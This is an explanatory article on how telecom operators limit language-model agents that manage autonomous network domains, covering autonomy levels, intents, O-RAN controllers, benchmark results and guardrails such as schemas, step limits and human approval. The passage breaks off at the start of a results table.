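# Policies and Guardrails for AI Models That Control Autonomous Network Domains

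## Autonomous network domains, intents and policies

An autonomous network is a telecommunications network that handles much of its own operation. People state what they want from the network, and it measures its own condition, decides what to change and makes the change. Operators, the companies that run mobile and fixed networks, have worked towards this for years using scripts and fixed rules. They are now adding large language models and smaller models trained for one kind of network task to the parts of the network that manage themselves. They must decide which actions a model may take alone and what happens when it makes a bad decision. They usually do this through policies and guardrails, and most of the terms used to describe these were in use before the models were introduced.

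### The control loop

The basic idea behind autonomous networks comes from computing. In October 2001 IBM warned that software systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. As a remedy, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described systems that manage themselves once an administrator has given them high-level objectives. Each unit of such a system consists of a managed part, such as a server or a database, and a manager, which is software that repeats four steps. The manager monitors the managed part and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes the plan, using a shared store of knowledge at every step. Engineers call this loop MAPE-K. According to Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, it is still a reference model for network automation.

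Suppose an operator sets a 15-millisecond limit on delay in one city's radio network. In the monitoring step, the manager collects delay and load figures from every cell, the area that one antenna serves. Analysis shows that delay in one cell has risen to 19 milliseconds because of a crowd of users, not a fault. In the planning step, the manager compares remedies and chooses to move some of those users to a neighbouring cell. It then sends new settings to the base stations. The loop is closed because the next round of measurement shows whether the delay fell and whether the change caused problems in the neighbouring cell.

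Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Automation would first collect information, then suggest actions, and later make lower-level decisions itself, leaving people with fewer, more general decisions. People would guide the automation through policies, by which Kephart and Chess meant goals and constraints expressed as rules or utility functions (formulas that score how good a given state is).

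### The autonomous domain

TM Forum, an industry association of telecom operators and their suppliers, applies the same loop to networks by dividing them into autonomous domains. Its *Autonomous Networks* (2020) describes an autonomous domain as the basic unit that can run a closed loop for a particular set of network operations. Each operator sets its own domain boundaries by technology, location, type of service or how it organises its maintenance teams. A domain can be part of the infrastructure, such as the access network or the core, or a service, such as voice calls over 4G.

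Two principles apply to every domain. First, the domain runs itself to meet a business objective and hides its inner workings from its users. Second, it cooperates with other domains through the layer above, which sends it statements of what to achieve instead of technical commands.

That upper layer is one of three. Resource operations take place inside each domain, service operations work across domains, and business operations deal with customers and partners. Closed loops run within the resource layer, between neighbouring layers, and through all three layers on behalf of the user. Intents become more technical as they pass down the layers. A business intent might state the terms of a service contract, a service intent the bandwidth or availability that the contract needs, and a resource intent the performance that one domain must deliver. The 15 ms request would reach the radio domain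 as a resource intent. TM Forum's later reference architecture, *Autonomous Networks* (2022), adds connections between domains in the same layer and from domains to a shared knowledge platform. TM Forum's *IG1251D AN Agent Architecture v1.0.0* puts AI agents and copilots in all three layers for Level 4, a high grade of autonomy on the TM Forum scale.

Hiding the inside of a domain makes it easier to combine networks from different vendors but harder to limit a model. The service layer can check that delay stayed under 15 ms, but it may not be able to detect which settings the radio domain changed to achieve that. TM Forum provides for business-level rules that hold across all domains, but its examples (availability, response times and repair times) are all outcomes. A rule about settings has to work inside the domain, unless the domain is designed to expose those settings.

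### Six levels of autonomy

TM Forum grades autonomy from Level 0, fully manual, to Level 5, fully autonomous. The grade depends on who performs each part of the work. The version in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) distinguishes five tasks:

| Task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Both | System | System | System | System |
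| Awareness | People | Both | Both | System | System | System |
| Analysis | People | People | Both | Both | System | System |
| Decision | People | People | People | Both | System | System |
| Intent and experience | People | People | People | People | Both | System |

An operator applies the scale to one scenario at a time, such as fault management in the radio network, so the same operator can be at Level 4 in one scenario and Level 2 in another. Most operators are at Level 2 or 3 today.

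Between Level 3 and Level 4, people no longer take part in analysis and decisions, and the source of the rules changes. At Level 2 the loop follows statically configured rules, and at Level 3 it follows policies that can change while the network runs. At Level 4, according to the *Level 4 industry blueprint*, AI generates rules so that the network can optimise itself. *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks* (Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the European standards body ETSI, describes the same step as a move from reacting to events to predicting them. For safety, the origin of the rules probably matters more than the prediction, because an engineer can read a hand-written rule before it runs. When the system writes the rules, the engineer has to set limits that apply to any rule it generates.

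Whether autonomous networks need AI is less settled than the industry's publicity suggests. The blueprint states flatly that Level 4 requires it. In the ETSI paper, Forbes and colleagues hold that the concepts behind autonomous networks, such as closed loops and intents, do not depend on AI, though they call it a strong accelerator. Both positions can be true, since the ETSI paper is about autonomous networks in general, but a good enough conventional optimiser would fit the table above just as well as a language model.

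People still have a role at Level 4. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the operators' association NGMN Alliance, describes a radio network that tunes itself continuously while people define intents and policies and handle exceptions.

### Intent, goal, policy and guardrail

*Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) gives the most careful definition of intent, as a set of operational goals and outcomes "defined in a declarative manner without specifying how to achieve or implement them". It was published as RFC 9315 in the document series of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The document records the consensus of a group in the IETF's research counterpart, the Internet Research Task Force, and is not an IETF standard.

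Clemm and colleagues give "Ensure VPN services have path protection at all times for all paths" as an example of intent, because it leaves open how the network should protect the paths. They class an instruction to raise an alert when traffic on a link passes a threshold as a rule, and an instruction to give an interface a certain address as configuration. Intent also persists after an operator sets it. They stress that the operator can't then forget about it, because a network that meets an intent at first can gradually stop meeting it, which they call intent drift.

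An intent may include its own constraints. In one example, the operator tells the network to maximise utilisation, even at the expense of service quality, unless quality has fallen 20% or more below its historical mean. That limit is part of the intent, so it disappears if the operator withdraws or rewrites the intent. An operator who wants a limit to outlast any particular intent has to define it elsewhere.

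In the NGMN Alliance's usage, a goal belongs to the AI agent (the software that reasons and acts on the operator's behalf). The agent turns a lasting intent, such as "Maintain 15 ms latency", into short-lived goals that suit current conditions, so the goals can change from minute to minute while the intent stays the same. A goal can be a direct instruction about how to proceed.

A policy is a rule that governs choices. In its classic form, it specifies an action to take when an event occurs and a condition is true. Clemm and colleagues point out that such rules specify what a system should do under which circumstances, but not what outcome the operator wants. When two policies conflict, a person or some outside logic has to decide which matters more, because neither policy contains that information. The policies that matter most for controlling a model are a narrower kind, in which the operator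 states which decisions it permits, requires or prefers.

A guardrail is a mechanism outside the model that enforces such rules by blocking or altering the model's inputs or outputs. Without a guardrail, a policy is only an instruction, which a model may misread or ignore. The industry tends to use "policy" and "guardrail" interchangeably, but the NGMN Alliance's design separates them. An input guardrail checks each request for safety and validity before a policy engine processes it, and an output guardrail makes the final check before a change reaches the live network.

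In the radio domain the four terms look like this, with every figure except the 15 ms made up for illustration:

| Term | In the radio domain | Who sets it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Keep delay under 15 ms | The operator | Until the operator changes or withdraws it |
| Goal | Move a third of the users in the crowded cell to its neighbour | The model | Until conditions change |
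| Policy | Never load one cell above 80% of its capacity to relieve another | The operator | Across many intents |
| Guardrail | A program that estimates the neighbour's load after the move and blocks the command if the estimate exceeds 80% | The operator's engineers | It runs on every command |

### The open radio network and its controllers

Much of the research on these limits uses the radio access network (RAN), the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the rest of the network through base stations. Traditional RAN equipment kept its control software closed to outsiders. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry standards body, specifies an open alternative. ETSI republishes the Alliance's specifications, including the *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026).

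At the centre of this design is the RAN Intelligent Controller, or RIC, a platform on which operators can install control applications. It has two parts. The near-real-time RIC runs loops that take between 10 milliseconds and one second, as *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* (2023) sets out, and its applications are xApps. The non-real-time RIC handles slower work such as policy management and the training of models. Its applications are rApps, and it sits inside the operator's wider management system. Three interfaces matter for what follows:

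- A1 carries policies, supplementary information and machine-learning models from the non-real-time RIC to the near-real-time RIC, and feedback in the other direction.
- E2 carries control messages from the near-real-time RIC to the base-station components, and returns their measurements.
- O1 connects the management system to the near-real-time RIC and the base-station components, so that it can configure them and collect longer-term data, as *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) explains.

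An intent enters this structure at the non-real-time RIC, the slowest controller. According to *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), this RIC parses the intent and works out which policies, rApps and xApps can satisfy it. In the tutorial's example, an operator wants to adjust scheduling (how radio capacity is shared among users) near a landmark in near real time. An rApp would be too slow, so the non-real-time RIC has to find xApps that can control scheduling and send them to the near-real-time RICs that control the base stations in that area.

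ETSI's *A1 interface* (2025) defines an A1 policy as a declarative policy, which expresses goals but not how to accomplish them. By the definitions of Clemm and colleagues, that is much closer to an intent than to a policy. For example, a message telling the near-real-time RIC to keep delay under 15 ms would be an A1 policy, while the 80% load rule in the table above is a policy in the ordinary sense. A reader who misses the difference could mistake an A1 policy, which is a target, for a safety limit.

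### Why rules alone are not enough, and why a model needs them

The NGMN Alliance acknowledges that fixed rules work well for repetitive tasks with clear boundaries. When a problem falls outside those boundaries, staff have to reassess the situation, change the workflow or write another script. Even twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a cell is overloaded or whether a neighbour is under repair, can combine in 2^20 ways, a little over a million. One rule can cover many combinations, but whoever writes it has to be confident that they all need the same treatment.

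Another weakness of rules for individual domains is that each domain can meet its own KPIs, the measures operators use to judge performance, while the service that spans them all still does not meet the customer's needs.

Language models can interpret a loosely worded objective, consider the current context and plan several steps, even in situations that no rule anticipated. The NGMN Alliance wants to use them for ambiguous and changing tasks, and to keep the existing deterministic controllers, which give the same response to the same input, wherever timing, stability and verification are critical. It envisions a language-model agent calling those controllers as tools of limited scope.

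Learned models introduce a kind of uncertainty that rule-based automation did not have. Belter and Głąbowski write that people designed the reasoning in older systems, even when the machine carried out a complex procedure. A learned model decides from patterns in its training data, while the network around it keeps changing. Forbes and colleagues list making complex decisions predictable and auditable among the unsolved technical problems on the way to Level 4. The NGMN Alliance's reason for its output guardrail is that an agent can produce hallucinated commands, which look plausible but have no sound basis, even when the policy engine has reached a logical decision.

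Whether a command is correct is a separate question from whether it is permitted. Belter and Głąbowski draw this distinction using the digital twin, a model of the network that live data keeps up to date. A twin can predict what an action is likely to do, but that prediction alone does not settle whether the action should go ahead under current conditions. In the crowded cell example, a command that brings the cell's delay down to 12 ms by pushing the neighbour to 95% load does what the intent asks but breaks the operator's policy. Another command might satisfy the policy by keeping the neighbour at 60% load, but move users to an antenna whose signal does not reach their street. The load check in the table would stop the first command and let the second through.

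## What the model does in the control loop

The first limit on a model is the job the operator gives it. A model that only writes explanations for engineers cannot change any cell's settings, so a person has to act on its mistake before the mistake affects the network. There are four main jobs, and each gives the model more direct influence than the one before. For the crowded cell described earlier, they would look like this:

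| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the network's state | Measurements, alarms, logs and an engineer's question | A diagnosis: a crowd is slowing this cell, not a fault | Lead the engineer to make the wrong change |
| Translate an intent into structured targets | The operator's request in ordinary language, sometimes with measurements | Fields that a controller can read: which traffic, which cells, what priority, 15 ms | Make the network pursue the wrong target until someone notices |
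| Choose a policy or its values | The targets and current conditions | A setting, such as how much stronger a neighbour's signal must be before a phone moves to it | Degrade service in every cell the policy covers, even when the target is right |
| Issue commands | Live measurements, again in every cycle | An order to move certain users now | Disrupt users at once, and again in the next cycle |

### From explanations to commands

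Jobs that give a model more power, such as changing a network rather than answering questions about it, are not always harder. In *MX-AI*, Chatzistefanidis, Leone and colleagues (2025) connected language-model agents to a working 5G test network and gave them 40 questions about its state and ten instructions to change it. GPT-4.1 scored 4.1 out of 5 for its answers and carried out all ten instructions correctly. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored only 1.9 for its answers but also carried out all ten instructions.

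A model has to pick the relevant facts out of logs, measurements and configuration records to explain the network's state. For an instruction such as setting one slice (a virtual network with its own share of capacity) to 10 Mbps, the model only has to choose the right tool and values, because the operator has already decided what to change. So the test shows little about how well a model would make that decision itself. The test also has only ten instructions, and a model that fails one time in twenty would still get all ten right about 60% of the time.

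A model's explanations depend heavily on which data it receives. In *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, Gajjar and Shah (2026) tested an agent on logs from open radio networks. The agent got every case wrong when they put all the data into its prompt. Letting it fetch data through a general-purpose interface made it accurate but used more than 1.6 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. An interface designed for telecom data cut token use by about 81% and kept the accuracy.

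Translating an operator's request into a policy, unlike choosing values, has a right answer, because the operator knows what the request meant. In *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models requests such as prioritising emergency video around a stadium until an event ends. The models had to fill in the fields of an A1 policy with values from fixed sets. With up-to-date measurements from 57 cells, every answer passed the format check, but one small model, Qwen3.5-4B-JSON, got the whole policy right in only about 7% of cases. A format check can't catch a valid but wrong policy, and in the simulation that followed, such a policy took effect and stayed in force until the next intent for the same traffic and cells.

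When a model chooses values, there may be no single right answer to check against. In Elkael, D'Oro and colleagues' *AgentRAN* (2025), an operator declares an emergency in which every sensor needs at least 30 Mbit/s. One agent then raises the target signal quality for the sensors and another gives them higher scheduling priority, while conventional programs in the base station carry out both decisions. *AgentRAN* also describes a possible failure in which the power agent keeps cutting the sensors' power by 3 dB (about half) at peak hours, although the operator has put efficient use of the spectrum first. Each cut could be a permitted setting, so the error shows up only when someone compares the agent's behaviour with the operator's intent over several hours.

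### Control timescales

A model can do a job only if it responds within the time limit of its control loop. The near-real-time RIC allows at most one second per loop, and the non-real-time RIC allows longer. Researchers are also testing dApps, control programs inside the base station that act in under 10 milliseconds.

Agents are slow mainly because they call the model several times for each task. In the MX-AI tests, GPT-4.1 took about 1.1 seconds per step and needed eight steps, or 8.8 seconds in total. The 3-billion-parameter Llama took 0.16 seconds per step, so one call would fit the faster loop, but the whole task took 1.3 seconds, which is too long for that loop. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues therefore placed their agents in the slower management layer.

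Li and colleagues measured single calls, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its minimum. They called four of the seven systems from Sydney on outside providers' servers and ran the other three on their own graphics processor. Jev, SemIf and AnyJev are decision models, which pick from listed options and return a probability instead of writing an answer piece by piece. The accuracy column covers requests about things such as "the busiest cells", where the model had to use measurements of 57 cells to pick the right area out of four.

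| Model | Median response | 95% of calls finish within | Calls that meet the 1 s limit | Right area found | Fee per 1,000 correct policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13.0 | 0.27 s | 0.37 s | 99.8% | 91% | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.50 s | 0.79 s | 97.5% | 96% | $0.56 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.26 s | 2.99 s | 17.9% | 97% | $0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.21 s | 6.37 s | 0% | 88% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-JSON | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 100% | 29% | None (own hardware) |
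| SemIf-Qwen3.5-4B | 0.36 s | 0.75 s | 99.9% | 14% | None (own hardware) |
| AnyJev (same 4B model) | 0.43 s | 0.87 s | 97.4% | 28% | None (own hardware) |

The network's interfaces add little delay. On a real software base station, the A1 stage took 16 to 19 milliseconds and E2 control took about 3. The model takes a second or two, so speeding up the protocols would barely reduce the total delay.

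A model that is fast enough for one request can still fall behind when several arrive together. When two intents arrived per second and four requests ran at once, Qwen3.8-Flash took a little over two seconds per request, so it could finish slightly fewer than two per second. The queue kept growing, and 5% of requests waited more than 20 seconds.

Whether slow translation harms users is less clear. In a simulated network of 21 cells, increasing the delay of a correct policy from 0.1 to 5 seconds raised the share of missed service targets among the affected users by 3.9 percentage points. How fast users moved and how often new intents arrived changed that share by up to 17 points. At the main test setting, no hosted language model did clearly worse than Jev, though GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each did so in one other setting, by 4.7 and 1.1 points respectively. Some differences changed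 sign when the simulator processed simultaneous events in another order, so the tests could have missed small penalties.

An operator whose requests are fairly predictable may not need a language model to translate them. In *Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (2026), a rule-based translator took 4.8 milliseconds per intent, while GPT-4.1-mini took about 4.2 seconds, mostly because of the trip to a remote server. Language models can still be useful in the slower loop. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) reports that adding one there to coordinate slices led to more accurate decisions about which slices to admit, lower resource use and shorter worst-case delays.

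### General and telecom-trained models

Small general models fall much further behind larger ones on some tasks than on others. In January 2026 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, published scores for nine general models in its *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*. GPT-5.2 scored 84% on telecoms questions and Ministral 8B scored 70%, but on finding the causes of faults in 5G logs they scored 75% and 19%. Newer models have since replaced these. The log test had only 100 cases, but a 56-point gap is far too large to be chance. The small models in Li and colleagues' test show a similar weakness, since guessing among the four areas would have scored 25%.

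Telecom training can make up for much of this. Nagesh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD*, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on networking questions from 12.9 to 21.7 out of 25. Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues (2026), in *OTel*, trained 17 language models on telecom documents, and the trained models scored 3.7 to 10 percentage points higher than the originals. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model answered 74% of questions correctly, and their 27-billion-parameter model answered 88%. Both teams tested their models on questions held back from their own training material and had another language model grade the answers, so the results may not carry over to an operator's own documents. Powell reports in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* that by July 2026 the three best models on the GSMA's benchmarks were all telecom-trained.

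A model can know a lot about networks and still fail to configure one. In the GSMA's late-2025 tests, which Powell describes in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*, the top models scored under 30 on turning a request into a valid configuration. *TeleCom-Bench* (2026) traces general models' failures to the same step, turning knowledge into a workflow that a machine can execute. The models in Li and colleagues' test scored around 90%, but they were newer and only had to select values from short lists, which leaves far fewer ways to be wrong than a full configuration does. Training on one narrow kind of configuration also helps. In *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025), a small model trained on commands for Cisco equipment worked faster than a tool built on a general model and produced fewer redundant commands.

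Specialised models are narrower in scope. OTel 2.0, which AT&T built from Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, handles only English text. According to its model card, *OTel 2.0 LLM 31B IT* on Hugging Face, the training data contained no network performance measurements, no signalling from the 5G core and no examples of using telecom tools. The card warns against treating the model's general training in tool use as evidence that it is ready to run telecom tools alone. A model can therefore top a telecom leaderboard without having been trained on the kind of data it would receive in a control loop.

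Fees matter little if the model runs only once per intent. A model that issues commands every second makes 86,400 calls, which would cost roughly $20 to $50 a day per controller at prices like those in the table. Local models avoid the fee but need hardware. In the MX-AI tests, models with 70 billion parameters or more used over 40 GB of graphics memory, compared with 2 GB for the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

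### The Net Analyzer rApp

*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp* (Ngo, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) presents an rApp built around GPT-4.1-mini that gives explanations and proposes values. It runs on the non-real-time RIC and looks for faults in how phones move between cells. Network events collect in a queue, and the model starts work on them when enough have built up or when no new ones have arrived for a while.

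The model works in three modes. In EVENT mode, it reads the batch and assesses whether the behaviour is normal. If it detects a possible problem, it can switch to NEXT mode and request more evidence, such as a log search or the current configuration. In HUMAN mode, it presents its explanation and proposed change to an engineer and waits for a decision. Separate software, the orchestration layer, allows another round of evidence only if the model requests one and the number of rounds is below a cap, which Ngo and colleagues set at five.

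The model can use tools to query logs and read configuration, within fixed limits on its requests. Ngo and colleagues prohibit it from changing the configuration directly. Once an engineer approves a proposed change, the orchestration layer sends the new values to the base stations over O1. The ban is therefore a guardrail and does not depend on the model obeying its prompt.

For the test, Ngo and colleagues set up two neighbouring indoor cells and deliberately misconfigured the rules for handover, the transfer of a phone from one cell to the next. A robot dog with a 5G camera walked a set path that repeatedly crossed the boundary, and its connection kept bouncing between the cells. In the published dialogue, which the researchers simplified, the rApp detects the repeated handovers, checks the logs, inspects the settings and recommends three changes:

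- raise the offset, the lead that the neighbour's signal needs, from 2 to 4 dB
- raise the hysteresis, an extra margin against switching back and forth, from 2 to 4 dB
- raise the time for which that lead must last from 100 to 320 milliseconds

The engineer approves the update and the orchestration layer applies it. Without the rApp, the video's frame rate fluctuated from about 25 seconds into the walk until about 60 seconds. With it, the video was visibly steadier.

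This shows that the design works from start to finish on real equipment, but not how often it would be right. The researchers planted a fault and did one run without the rApp and one with it. They plotted the frame rate but gave no averages, and they did not test a misleading log or a wrong proposal. The screenshot of the applied update lists an offset of 6, a hysteresis of 4 and a time of 3, without units. These may be codes for particular values, but they don't obviously match the recommendation. The diagnosis is also a little odd, though an engineer in a hurry could easily approve it. It gives signal differences of less than 1 dB as the cause, but with an offset and a hysteresis of 2 dB each, a neighbour should need a lead of about 4 dB to trigger a handover, unless another setting lowers the threshold.

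### Proposing changes or controlling the network

The Net Analyzer fits a pattern that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set out in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*. In their survey, language models gather evidence and draft changes, while established controllers, checks and approval procedures keep the authority to execute them. Zhang and colleagues rate systems separately on how they decide, how they adapt, what they know, how they communicate and how much authority they have. The scale for authority has five grades:

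- C0: people select and approve every substantive action.
- C1: the system proposes actions and a person approves each one.
- C2: the system handles routine tasks within guardrails and escalates unusual ones.
- C3: the system acts across a wider scope without approval for each action, under explicit constraints.
- C4: the network governs itself within declared operating conditions.

The Net Analyzer is at C1 by these definitions. Google's B4, a conventional controller that optimises the routes of traffic between data centres, is at C2. A language-model assistant that drafts changes stays at C0 or C1, even though it draws on much broader knowledge. B4's higher level is reasonable because engineers can write down its objectives and limits and check its decisions against them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system should get more authority only when there is evidence that its decisions and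 knowledge are good enough for the tasks. They hold that checks and rollback limit the damage from mistakes but cannot make up for a system that can't do the work.

Gajjar and Shah argue that this leaves too much to controllers with serious weaknesses. A learned controller built for one task can't read an operator's request, and it may behave erratically in conditions missing from its training. Two such controllers can also conflict, for example when one saves energy and the other maximizes spectrum use. Gajjar and Shah want a language model to coordinate all the controllers and call them as tools. Elkael and colleagues argue that a conventional learned controller needs retraining when the goal changes, whereas a language-model agent can act on a new intent straight away.

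The two camps divide the work in similar ways but disagree over who sets the controllers' limits. Gajjar and Shah accept that language models are too slow to schedule traffic every few milliseconds, so they would leave scheduling to specialised controllers and put large models in the slower RIC and small ones in the faster RIC. In *Agentic Open RAN* (2026), a slower rApp writes typed policies and faster xApps enforce them deterministically. In Gajjar and Shah's design, the small model rewrites the scheduler's objective and operating bounds as conditions change, so the operator still needs hard limits that the model cannot alter.

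Li and colleagues tested part of this dispute. In one arrangement, the model translated each intent once, and a numerical xApp adjusted traffic priorities every second within a fixed range around the level the model had set. In the other, called direct control here, the model read new measurements every second and set the priorities in every cell itself. Direct control clearly increased the share of missed service targets in five of 28 comparisons and clearly reduced it in none. Its average throughput was higher, at 1.46 to 1.56 Mbit/s against 1.39 to 1.47, but those figures come from single runs. For an operator with service contracts to meet, these results favour the xApp. However, the simulation included only ordinary changes in load and movement, and Gajjar and Shah's case is based largely on unfamiliar faults, for which a numerical xApp has no rule to follow.

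## Limiting the settings a model can choose

Operators can rule out many bad decisions by limiting in advance which settings a model may change, what values each setting can take, and how fast it can change. Ordinary software applies these limits to whatever the model proposes. This works even when nobody has predicted the mistake. But the limits don't determine which permitted value is best, or whether a specific change should go ahead at a specific moment.

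The handover bias, for example, is a number of decibels that a base station adds to a neighbouring cell's signal when it compares that cell with the phone's current one. A positive bias sends phones to the neighbour sooner, so a controller can raise it to relieve a crowded cell. Too much bias moves phones onto a signal that is too weak to serve them well.

### From a schema to a budget of changes

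An operator could limit the handover bias in six ways. The range and step come from A1GENT, a system described below. The waiting time and budget are illustrative.

| Limit | Rule for the handover bias | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Typed schema | The answer is a number of decibels for a named pair of cells | Free text, invented fields |
| Permitted operations | The model may change the bias but not the transmit power | Kinds of change that the operator never meant to delegate |
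| Range | −6 to 6 dB | Extreme values |
| Maximum step | 1.1 dB per change | Sudden jumps |
| Waiting time | 10 seconds between changes to the same pair | A second change before the first has taken effect |
| Budget | 12 changes a minute across the network | Many small changes at once |

A typed schema is a form with fixed fields, each of which accepts one kind of value. Designers must decide how to handle values that break its rules. A1GENT clamps an out-of-range value, moving it to the nearest limit. *Agentic AI-RAN* instead rejects any output that breaks its schema or resource limits, substitutes a conservative default and logs the rejection. Rejection is probably better for large errors. If a model outputs 60 dB instead of 0.6 dB, clamping changes it to 6 dB, the strongest bias allowed, which looks like an intended setting.

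*Agentic AI-RAN* also has a short catalogue of permitted operations, called skills. The controller can cap a cell's power, reallocate resource blocks (the units in which a base station shares out radio capacity), adjust a handover threshold, or scale a slice up or down. The definition of each skill covers what must be true before it runs, its limits, its intended effect, its cost and how to undo it. The controller can also chain skills. To deal with interference, for example, it might cap the interfering cell's power, give more blocks to the affected slice and then adjust the handover threshold to spread the load.

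A cooldown is a waiting time during which the same setting can't be changed again. *Agentic AI-RAN* adds a dwell window, during which the controller can't reverse a change unless a hard safety check fires, and a deadband, which makes it ignore small fluctuations in the measurements. All of these prevent a controller from reacting to the effects of its own changes, for example by moving users to a neighbouring cell and then moving them straight back because that cell is now busy.

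Even so, limits on individual settings can allow a large total change. If each of nine cells has a separate bias towards each of the other eight, the network has 72 biases. A model could raise all 72 by 1.1 dB at once without breaking any individual limit, and only a limit on total change across the network would prevent this.

The step limit and the range combine in one formula. If x is the current value, p the value the model proposes, s the maximum step, and L and U the lower and upper limits, then:

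new value = min(U, max(L, x + min(s, max(−s, p − x))))

The inner part limits the change to s in either direction, and the outer part keeps the result within the range. Suppose the bias is 0 dB and the model keeps outputting 8 dB. Five changes of 1.1 dB raise the bias to 5.5 dB, and the sixth raises it only to the 6 dB maximum. With a 10-second wait between changes, this takes at least 50 seconds. Without the wait, a controller that acts every second would take five seconds.

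In this formula, the range overrides the step limit. If the operator narrows the range to ±3 dB while the bias is at 5.5 dB, the next update cuts the bias by 2.5 dB, more than twice the maximum step. An operator who wants a gradual change has to narrow the range in stages.

Some evidence suggests that limits on the pace of change matter. *Agentic AI-RAN* reports a simulation with 12 cells and 20 users, in which the researchers removed one part of the controller at a time. Energy use, control messages and the number of actions rose most when they removed the gate, which checks each change against limits on rate, scope and resources. Large changes had side effects, and the controller then made more changes to correct them. The gate also checks predicted risk and uncertainty, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the simple limits. The chart scales every measure between the best and worst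 variants, so it doesn't show how much worse the worst variant was.

### A1GENT's typed policies

A1GENT, the system in *Agentic Open RAN*, applies all these kinds of limits to the language model that its rApp uses to write policies for three xApps.

The rApp first chooses an overall priority (service quality, load or energy) according to the phase of events and coarse measurements. It then turns the intent into numbers. The importance of each objective becomes a weight, which picks a point between a cautious preset and an aggressive one:

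- step in the handover bias = 0.5 + load weight × (1.5 − 0.5) dB
- target download speed = 0.3 + quality weight × (0.8 − 0.3) Mbit/s

A load weight of 0.6 gives a step of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 dB, and a quality weight of 0.6 gives a target of 0.6 Mbit/s. As long as the load weight is between 0 and 1, the step is between 0.5 and 1.5 dB, however the model interprets the intent.

Each xApp registers a schema for the policies it accepts, and the rApp can only fill in the values. Before publishing a policy, the rApp checks it against the schema, applies the ranges and rate limits, and gives the policy a new version number. If the model misses its deadline or returns invalid output, a simple formula blends the presets instead. The hard limits are in configuration that policy messages can't change. The rApp enforces these limits before publication, and the xApps enforce them again in every cycle.

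The xApps run once a second and never wait for the rApp. When no new policy arrives, they keep using the last one. This keeps the network under control if the model fails, but an emergency policy could stay in force after the emergency has ended.

The service-quality xApp finds users whose download speed or signal quality has fallen below target and proposes moving them to a neighbouring cell with spare capacity. The load xApp pairs overloaded cells with underused ones, adjusts the bias between them and sometimes moves one heavy user. The energy xApp puts idle cells to sleep and wakes them when demand returns.

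*Agentic Open RAN* calls this faster loop deterministic, but its algorithms show that each xApp also queries the language model, without waiting for a reply. A valid reply can change which neighbour the service-quality xApp picks or the order in which the load xApp handles its pairs. The model has more influence over the energy xApp, which proposes sleep for a cell if the cell passes the idle tests *or* if the model recommends it. The model can therefore cause the xApp to propose sleep for a busy cell, and only later checks, such as cooldowns and the minimum number of active cells, could block the change. Requiring both conditions would limit the model to cells that pass the idle tests.

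The rApp then merges the proposals. It removes duplicates that affect the same user or cell and ranks the rest in a fixed order, with energy first, then service quality, then load. After a last check against the ranges, timers and budgets, it sends the remaining actions to the network. The fixed order makes the result reproducible and easy to audit, but it stays the same whatever the intent. If the energy xApp proposes putting a cell to sleep and the service-quality xApp proposes moving a struggling user into it, the sleep proposal ranks higher even in an emergency. The operator has to prevent this before the merge by making the emergency policy's conditions for sleep strict enough.

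### What A1GENT's tuner may change

A1GENT also adjusts its own policy values. Every 30 to 60 seconds, its Adaptive Policy Tuner reviews recent measurements and a log of past actions and their effects, then proposes small edits. If users bounce between cells, it lengthens the minimum time a user must stay in one. If a cell stays overloaded after several safe changes to the bias, it slightly increases the step size. If cells wake up soon after going to sleep, it makes the conditions for sleep stricter.

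The tuner needs no training and has no learned reward to exploit. It decides whether to raise or lower a value using simple tests, such as whether the last increase helped. Each value it edits has its own range, maximum step and cooldown, and an edit can expire, which restores the old value. The log records the old and new values, the source, the reason and the time. Zhang and colleagues place systems that update themselves within authorised limits in their highest grade of adaptability, and warn that more adaptable systems need closer monitoring to catch unreliable updates.

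According to *Agentic Open RAN*, the tuner never edits hard limits, which include minimum stays and cooldowns. The boundary is not entirely clear, however, because the tuner sets 12 of the 17 policy fields, including the minimum stay in a cell and the ban on repeated handovers. The operator's intent sets four fields through the language model, and the platform sets one, the cap on uplink interference, without a language model.

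The two statements are consistent if the tuner can change the value but not its bounds. Suppose the minimum stay is 10 seconds and the tuner may set it anywhere from 5 to 20. The hard limit is then 5 seconds, so an operator who needs a guaranteed 10 has to raise the lower bound to 10.

### A1GENT in simulation

The researchers tested A1GENT in a simulated network with three sites, nine cells and 20 users. Two-thirds of the users moved in random directions and the rest moved like vehicles. The test had a normal phase, an emergency with a traffic surge, and a recovery. In the emergency, the intent was to protect vulnerable users and keep cells from overloading. A1GENT used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The baseline was a standard handover rule, which moves a phone when its signal quality is poor and a neighbouring cell's is better by a set margin. A1GENT worked on top of this rule, which stayed active.

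| Measure | Baseline | A1GENT |
|---|---|---|
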